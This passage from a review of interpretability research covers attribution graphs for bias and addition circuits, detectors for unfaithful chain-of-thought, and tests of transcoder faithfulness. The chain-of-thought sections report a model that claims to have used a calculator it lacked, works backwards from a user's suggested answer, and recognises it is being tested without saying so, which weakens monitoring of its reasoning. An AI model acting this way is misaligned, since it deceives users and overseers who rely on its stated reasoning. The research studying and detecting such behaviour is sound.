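Suppressing features can change an answer even when those features weren't its main cause. In the graph for the chocolate answer, the bias features had only a weak influence. Several stronger paths ran to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, probably because the model had been trained directly on recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer.

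The researchers knew how Marks and colleagues had trained the model, so this case doesn't show that graphs would reveal a bias nobody suspected. The "biases" are also odd preferences in a scoring system, so the case is weak evidence about how models represent prejudice against groups of people.

### Few graphs of social stereotypes

Very little published work uses attribution graphs to study social stereotypes. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues described social biases as underexplored, and the few relevant graphs since then are small parts of methods papers. A lack of tools is unlikely to be the reason, since the 2025 post *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* reports that users had already made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

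*GKnow* (2026) distinguishes factual gender, as in the link between "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, as in the link between "nurse" and "she". It studies both with circuit analysis and neuron ablation.

A graph in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) covers a factual case, tracing why a model continues "The princess lost" with "her". Its nodes are components of the model's weights instead of transcoder features. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which rises to 1.000 when only the graph's 150 components are active. But the probability falls to 0.443 when the researchers mask the other components in the most damaging way they can find, so the graph leaves out some of the relevant computation.

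The closest case to a study of stereotypes is a short one in the appendix to Arora and colleagues' paper. In the prompt, a user says that they go to the gym regularly and lift heavy weights, then asks for an imaginary Wikipedia biography box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the gender field, and traced why the model continued with "Male". They built similar prompts for female and non-binary users.

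One neuron's attribution scores perfectly separated the male examples from the others, averaging 5.2% on the male examples and 1.0% on the rest. Many of the identified neurons have descriptions that refer to gender markers or pronouns. Such neurons can help show that the model has assigned a gender to the user, but they are of little use in explaining how it infers "Male" from weightlifting.

Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively contrived, because the biography box forces the model to state a gender it might otherwise never mention. In an ordinary conversation, an assumption about gender could affect the model's advice without appearing in any single word, but an attribution graph has to start from a particular output. They also found that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to find even when one knows what to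 look for.

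## Arithmetic studied by several methods

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run every sum and record exactly when a feature or neuron is active. They can't do this for features such as Texas or gender, because nobody can list every text that should activate them, so the labels on those features are partly guesswork. Several teams have also studied addition with different methods, sometimes in the same models, which makes it a good task for comparing the methods' results.

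### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They labelled the features using operand plots, which are 100-by-100 grids with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The colour of each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for that pair of numbers. A feature that responds to the size of one number produces a stripe parallel to an axis, and one that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 produces a regular grid of 100 dots.

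The graph has two main paths, which run in parallel, and another of intermediate precision.

| Step | Rough-size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Near 36 plus near 60 | 6 + 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, but neither is enough alone. The rough path can be off by almost 5 without changing the result. Haiku seems not to need a separate step for carrying the 1 from 6 + 9, because the rough size already includes it. However, when a user asks how it got the answer, Haiku describes carrying the 1.

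### Why there is a lookup step

It might seem simpler for a "sum ends in 5" feature to read the two numbers directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why this can't work. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and reaches 1.5 on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more, and the feature is active on a sum that isn't 5. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

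A lookup feature gets around the constraint by responding to one combination of digits. If it receives 1 when the first number ends in 6 and another 1 when the second ends in 9, a threshold of 1.5 makes it activate only when both are true. A later feature can then take input from many lookup features and activate whenever any of them does. The connections between Haiku's features fit this description, and the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Its features for saying a number ending in 5, for example, receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

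### What steering did to the answer

To test the graph, the researchers set each supernode to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left most of the rough-size path intact. The model then answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself.

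That explanation doesn't hold up well in the other direction. Suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the "near 92" features but did not change the last-digit path. Suppressing the "6 + 9" lookup feature spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the graph does not predict which wrong answer an edit will produce.

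### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion without transcoders. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama-3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly.

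The researchers plotted when each of these neurons was active and found that many follow a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68", this neuron and many others each make 158 slightly more likely. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one of these rules.

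Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model usually still answered correctly because several other rules favoured the right answer. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules.

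Llama-3 8B had more applicable neurons, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but together those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. Its errors therefore did not come from a shortage of rules.

### Numbers as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that the activations for a number *a* in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B fit a generalised helix:

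h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term places numbers along a line, and each pair of cosine and sine terms places them on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers.

A model could add numbers on these circles by adding their angles, which researchers call the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 342°, the position of 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in a small transformer, a single circle also gives high scores to the answer's neighbours, and the model gets a more precise result by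 using several circles at once.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching it into prompts with a different first number, replacing the activation at that number's token with the helix fit for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The model therefore uses most of what the helix captures. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer.

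The middle step is the least certain. Rotating one number by another requires multiplying their cosines and sines, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models do something like this but could not isolate the calculation.

Periodic patterns alone are also weak evidence that a model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in simple counts of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from it. Patching the helix is a better test of whether the model uses the pattern.

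### One mechanism in different units?

In all three accounts, the model combines partial answers at the final token, mostly through its MLPs. The accounts also divide the problem in similar ways.

| Account | Last digit of the sum | Size of the sum | Least certain part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (Ameisen and colleagues) | "6 + 9", then "ends in 5" | "Near 36 plus near 60", then "near 92" | Whether the original model takes the same steps |
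| Neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Rules about remainders, such as whether the result is even | Rules about ranges | Whether the researchers' categories match the model's |
| Rotations (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | The line and the circle with period 100 | How the model combines two rotations |

A neuron that is active whenever the sum is even also has a period of 2, so the second and third accounts can both be true of it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence of this in Llama-3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that help add numbers. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and each neuron writes to the circle that matches its activity pattern.

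The accounts differ more over whether the rules are applied in order. Nikankin and colleagues treat the rules as an unordered collection, while the attribution graph shows lookup features feeding sum features, which then combine into the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call this structure a "graph of heuristics". Some of Haiku's features, such as those for sums that begin with 9 or 95, also don't fit the rotation account.

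The three accounts probably describe much the same kind of mechanism in different units. The rotation account best explains how a model represents numbers, and the feature account best explains how it adds them. Lookup features could be the missing step between the helices, but nobody has tested this within a single model. The choice of unit also affects how complicated the mechanism looks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, uses the lookup features as an example of how finely transcoders can divide a computation.

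### The same parts in other tasks

The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table where costs rose by about $9,000 per row and the entry after $26,880 began with 35.

The most surprising case was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for "1995" contains features for journals founded around 1960, along with five features also seen in the simple sums. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

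A model also has to add when the sum isn't the final answer. To complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku must use 9 as an intermediate result and output 27. In the graph, the "4 + 5" features still make the model more likely to output "9". Other features respond to the type of expression and help start the multiplication, which uses the 9.

Feucht and colleagues found a similar two-step process when Llama-3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could move six places around it. Patching the layer 18 representation of the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months produced "February". Patching from the month question into an ordinary sum often produced "14", and sometimes "114". The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays and hours.

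This also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. It often failed on questions such as "Which month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers patched from month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, the correct sum (30 in the October example) appeared in 63% of cases. The model had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Longer sums and the problem of carrying

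Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied three-digit sums and found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one example, they patched the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. This changed only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama-3 8B, such patches produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in the 70-billion-parameter version were about half as high.

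These groups are much less compact than the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are fragments of these groups. For instance, a neuron that is active for even results belongs to the units group, and one that is active for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group.

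The main experiments avoided sums that require carrying. When the researchers patched in units from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, the model favoured 572 over 582. The patch changed the last digit but did not add the carried 1 to the tens digit. Another part of the network must handle carrying, possibly a path that estimates the sum's rough size, like the one in Haiku.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3 8B Instruct that detected carries almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32. The probes could reliably read the individual digits of the sum only after layer 28, yet Baeumel and colleagues could change those digits by patching layers 15 to 24 of the base model. As with stereotypes, the layer where a probe succeeds does not reliably indicate where an edit will work.

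Carries have been harder to control. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on two-digit and four-digit sums in models that write out their reasoning. The researchers edited a learned subspace for carries and copied short stretches of the residual stream between prompts. Neither method supported a simple account of how the models carry, but the activations may still contain information about carries.

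### Labels that looked right

Ameisen and colleagues made many errors when they labelled addition features from text examples alone, such as mistaking the "6 + 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. An operand plot makes the difference obvious, because the first should respond to 100 of the 10,000 sums and the second to 1,000.

The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate size with different precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few sums, but the researchers could not tell from the examples whether the features were really that narrow or those sums were just common in the dataset. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusing requests, which can differ in dozens of subtle ways and have no operand plot that would reveal a wrong label.

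## Comparing a model's written reasoning with its circuits

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying the 1, but the attribution graph shows parallel paths with no such step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in training required those explanations to match how it adds.

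An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Haiku's explanation came after its answer, so it could not have influenced the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. A chain of thought can still be unfaithful if the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, or if the model computes a step by a different method from the one it describes.

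### What changing the text can miss

Many tests of faithfulness change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these tests, including inserting mistakes, deleting steps and making the model answer early. If a researcher deletes half the steps and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the deleted steps.

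These tests are much better at finding the first kind of unfaithfulness than the second. Suppose a user asks a model to multiply a cosine by 5 and suggests that the answer is 4. The model writes that the cosine is 0.8 and the answer is 4, but it wrote 0.8 only because that gives the suggested answer. If a researcher changes the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model may well answer 3. The reasoning then passes the test, because the answer depends on the written step. The test doesn't check where the 0.8 came from, which a researcher can investigate by tracing an attribution graph back from the token "0.8".

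### A calculation, a guess and an answer worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's written reasoning with its circuits on three similar problems. The first was floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Haiku wrote that the square root is 0.8, which is correct and gives an answer of 4. The graph shows that it reached 0.8 by finding the square root of 64, so this written step was faithful.

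The second problem replaced the square root with cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. Haiku gave a value anyway and claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without caring whether it is true. The evidence that Haiku guessed is indirect, because the transcoder might have missed a real calculation.

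In the third problem, the user asked about the same cosine but said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine is 0.8. In the graph, this value depended on the user's 4 and on the next step, multiplying by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that would produce it, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. The value is wrong whether the angle is in radians, where the cosine is about 0.76, or in degrees, where it is about 0.92.

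The researchers confirmed the role of the suggestion by suppressing features along this path. They also changed the suggested number in the prompt, and the cosine Haiku gave changed as expected if it were working backwards from that number. A suggestion of 3, for example, requires a cosine of at least 0.6 and less than 0.8.

Varying the suggestion in this way does not require looking inside the model, and the suggestion is an obvious part of the prompt to vary. The graph is more useful when the part to vary is not obvious, such as when a number could have come from anywhere in a long document. The graph does not explain why Haiku relied on the suggestion, partly because it leaves out what determines where attention heads attend. Relying on the suggestion can be reasonable, since a person who has worked through a problem is often right, but the step is unfaithful because Haiku presented the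 result as its own calculation.

### Classifying steps by the shape of their graphs

A person had to interpret each of these graphs, which isn't practical for long chains of thought. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect faulty steps automatically. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), first appeared in October 2025. It builds an attribution graph for each step and uses only the graph's shape, not what the features represent.

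The researchers trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model work step by step through Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps. For GSM8K, the larger Llama 3.3 70B judged each step, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its judgements by hand.

They then pruned each graph and reduced it to a list of measurements:

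- the number of features left, and how confident the model was in its next token
- the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations and influence, and the number of features in each layer
- how densely the nodes are connected, and whether a few of them act as hubs

A classifier made of many small decision trees learned to predict from these measurements whether a step was wrong. The table compares it with the best of ten other methods, which use either the model's output probabilities or its activations. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that a method flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

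| Task | Ranking score, CRV | Ranking score, best alternative | False alarms, CRV | False alarms, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The shape of a graph clearly contains information about errors, especially in arithmetic, but researchers may not need a graph to find it. The two probes in the comparison scored 53% to 56%, barely better than guessing, but a better probe might detect the same errors with much less computation.

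CRV is also far from a usable error detector. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or about 100 in every 50,000. To catch 95 of those 100 errors, the classifier would also have to flag about 39,500 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and acknowledge that it needs too much computation for everyday use.

Training the classifier on one task and testing it on the others showed that the signs of error are highly specific to each task, so the classifier has not learned a general pattern of bad reasoning. This may be because the model uses different circuits for different tasks, and these circuits can fail in different ways.

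The researchers also used the graphs to correct some of the model's mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied before finishing an addition that should have come first. They found a feature related to multiplication that had become active too early. When they suppressed it, the model did the steps in the right order and solved the problem.

This is good evidence that the feature contributed to that mistake, but weaker evidence for the classifier, because the researchers changed a feature whose meaning they had worked out, while the classifier uses only measurements such as density and the number of nodes. Those measurements could reflect a cause of the error or a side effect such as the model's uncertainty.

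### Wrong is not the same as unfaithful

Zhao and colleagues labelled steps as correct or incorrect, so CRV learned to detect errors. Faithfulness is a separate question, as variations on the Haiku problems show:

| | The model did what it wrote | The model did something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The step is correct** | Finding √0.64 from √64 | Working backwards from a suggestion that happens to be right |
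| **The step is wrong** | Making a slip in a real calculation | Guessing a cosine and claiming to have used a calculator |

A perfect error detector would flag both cases in the bottom row but miss the one at the top right. That case may matter most to someone who supervises a model by reading its written reasoning, because nothing in the text looks wrong. Haiku's explanation of addition is similar, since carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59.

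Shen and colleagues make the same distinction and trained a detector on labels for faithfulness instead. Their method, CIE-Scorer, compares two representations of each sentence in the reasoning, one from its circuit and one from the model's activations as it processes the text:

1. In each sentence, it discards the tokens the model was most certain about. It scores the others by replacing each one, letting the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measuring how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change.
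2. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens and builds a small attribution graph from them. A neural network converts this graph into the first vector for the sentence.
3. It averages the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence to get the second vector.
4. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector. Each sentence connects to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if the distance between the two networks is above a threshold.

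The distance is

min over π of Σ [α (A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π_ik π_jl

where the sum runs over *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. X₁ and X₂ hold the sentence vectors, A₁ and A₂ hold the strengths of the links, and π describes how closely the method matches each sentence in one network with each sentence in the other. The first term measures differences in the links and the second measures differences in the sentences. Suppose there are three sentences and the best match pairs each one with itself. If the links are identical, two pairs of vectors are identical and the third pair has a squared distance of 0.9, the second term averages 0.3. With α at 0.5, the distance is 0.15.

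Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's reasoning in FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark they had helped create. People had labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares CIE-Scorer's accuracy with that of CRV, retrained on these labels, and that of a language model that judged the text using a detailed scoring guide.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model judge |
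|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0% | Ran out of memory | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 78.0% | Ran out of memory | 70.2% |

CIE-Scorer was the most accurate method on all four sets. By F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, its lead over the judge was smaller on three of them, at 1.4 points on logic, 4.2 on misconceptions and 2.5 on algebra. These differences could easily be noise. Both circuit methods' accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 examples, and at that size chance typically shifts an accuracy by about 4 points. The other methods may also have been tested on different examples. On TruthfulQA, their accuracies all fit a set of 90 examples, but the circuit methods' 78.0% and 68.0% do not.

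The circuits seem to contribute, because removing the network that encodes them lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Some of what the detector learned transferred between subjects. A version trained on biology reached about the same F1 on logic as one trained on logic, but transfer to and from algebra was much weaker. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signs of error depend on the task.

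It is less clear that the distance measures a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it did. Training pushes the distance down for reasoning labelled faithful and up for reasoning labelled unfaithful, so the two groups would be expected to differ whatever the vectors represent. The results for two kinds of unfaithfulness that the training labels did not separate are more informative. Reasoning that justified an answer chosen in advance correlated mainly with differences between the sentence vectors (0.58, compared with 0.22 for the links), while reasoning with broken connections between steps correlated mainly with differences in the links (0.61, compared with 0.24 for the vectors).

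The labels are the main difficulty. People assigned them from visible signs, such as steps that do not support the answer, because they could not see how the model had reached it. A detector trained on these labels learns to find reasoning that looks unfaithful to a careful reader. It may miss cases where the text looks fine but the model reached its answer in a different way, and these are the cases where circuits would be most useful.

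So CRV detects errors, and CIE-Scorer detects something closer to what people regard as unfaithful. Showing that a graph detector can find unfaithfulness would require labels that don't depend on how the text looks. Researchers could get such labels by varying a suggested answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did. If a written step changes with the suggestion, the model did not calculate it independently, even if the step is correct. Researchers could then test the detector on steps that are all correct but only some of which depend on a suggestion, which neither the CRV study nor the CIE-Scorer study did.

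### Graphs that link words instead of features

A simpler approach identifies which earlier words influenced each new one, without tracing the features in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a framework for doing this. They also call the result an "attribution graph", but its nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the response, or whole sentences to save computation, rather than transcoder features.

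CAGE starts with any existing method for scoring how much each earlier token influenced the next one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. It then adds up the influence along every route, using the formula that Ameisen and colleagues apply to features.

The table uses invented values for the cosine problem to illustrate the method's advantage. It shows the direct influences on the two numbers that the model writes.

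| Written number | From the cosine expression | From the user's suggestion | From the written "0.8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.8" | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Final "4" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Earlier methods measure only the prompt's direct influence on the final answer, which is 0.2 for the cosine expression and 0.1 for the user's suggestion. CAGE also includes the influence that passes through the written "0.8", which raises the suggestion's total to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the expression's to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

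Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets that require several steps of retrieval or reasoning. CAGE improved attribution quality by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case.

CAGE could expose the influence of a suggested answer without transcoders. But it would not distinguish a model that worked backwards from the suggestion from one that actually calculated the answer and used the suggestion to check it. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads through a response, not an interpretation of the model's internal computation. CAGE also removes negative scores, which hides cases where one word makes another less likely. And because the influences always add up to 1, the graph has no equivalent of an error node to show how much it fails to explain.

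### Reasoning that models don't write down

All these methods need written reasoning to check, and newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. It also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

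This ability weakens the assumption that a hard task forces a model to write down its important steps, which people rely on when they read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The ability is not unfaithfulness in itself, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 isn't hiding anything by not writing out the multiplication. Greenblatt's tests of two-step and three-step recall measured a narrow version of the ability. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range, with 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. It compares how each model performs without written reasoning with the time a person would need for the same questions.

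A model's written reasoning can omit information relevant to safety. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested or reasoned about how its work would be graded, but did not always include this in its chain of thought.

Anthropic's researchers have found such thoughts by reading activations directly, without building a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

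A description like this can show what a model represents but, like the Jacobian lens, not how one representation leads to the next. The training also directly rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Lindsey writes that his team now puts less emphasis on fully reverse-engineering models and more on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that their output doesn't mention.

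## Tests of whether a traced circuit is the real one

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares checking a traced circuit to identifying a sorting algorithm. Many algorithms give the same sorted list, so a correct result does not show which one the program used. Similarly, the replacement model used to build an attribution graph can match the original model's outputs without taking the same steps, so it may lack mechanistic faithfulness. Patching works on the original model, but the circuits it finds can vary with the prompts, the metric and the kind of ablation.

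### Comparing predicted and actual changes

If the stand-in works the way the original does, the same change should have the same effect on both. In one of several tests of this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how far the model's predictions moved. A feature's total influence on the output, counted over all routes, predicted this movement better than its direct edges to the logits did, and the direct edges predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. This supports using total influence to decide what to prune. The rank correlation of 0.72 for the effects of one feature on another measures agreement only in the order of those effects, not their size.

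A stricter test compared the whole local replacement model with the original 18-layer model. The researchers made the same change to both, such as altering one early feature at one token position, and measured how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

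To illustrate these numbers in two dimensions, suppose the original model's activations shift by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The replacement reproduces most of the real shift but also shifts by 0.6 in a direction in which the original doesn't move.

These errors compound over later layers. The direction of the shift becomes less accurate, and its size can become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause this. In the original model, a larger residual stream is divided by a larger number, which limits the growth of a change. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects one or two layers later than for a long chain of effects. Per-layer transcoders predicted the directions about as accurately. Their errors started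 smaller but grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

Another test compares a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran this test on six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched those of the original MLPs less closely than a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the match, so the features that differ most from neurons add little faithfulness on this measure, even if they are easier to read.

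### Networks with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true circuit in a large model, so some researchers trace small networks whose mechanism they know. Olah used a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The layer handles each number separately, with one unit for positive values and one for negative values. Per-layer transcoders normally found these units.

Olah then made one input much more common than the others, so that it made up 5% of the training data. This input had a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for the whole input, although the original layer has no such feature. It did so because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features, and memorising this input takes one active feature instead of the three needed to represent its units separately.

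The mistake doesn't show on the repeated input. For example, a feature could write ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. Given (1, 1, 1), it correctly produces (1, 1, 1), but if the first number rises to 1.1, it produces (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) while the original layer produces (1.1, 1, 1). When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small responses that a good explanation should ignore.

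A per-layer transcoder has limited room to go wrong because it has to match the original after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room, since its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the result in a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and works out whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Its first layer has four neurons:

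e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are both 1 and the answer *i* is 1. If *d* changes to 1, *g* falls to 0 and so does *i*. The second layer depends entirely on the first layer's outputs.

The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned a second-layer feature that is active when the answer is true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features and represented the network's two-step circuit as a set of one-step circuits. Four of its first-layer features were each active for one of the four inputs with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate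 results and the answer.

The CLT's penalty favors this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so writing to one more layer adds little. Suppose the penalty is tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a), with *c* and the activation *a* both equal to 1. A first-layer feature that writes one unit to *e* and one to *g* has a decoder length of √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89. If it also writes one unit to the answer, its length becomes √3 and its penalty rises by 0.05 to 0.94. Representing the real second step with a separate second-layer feature would instead add tanh(1) = 0.76.

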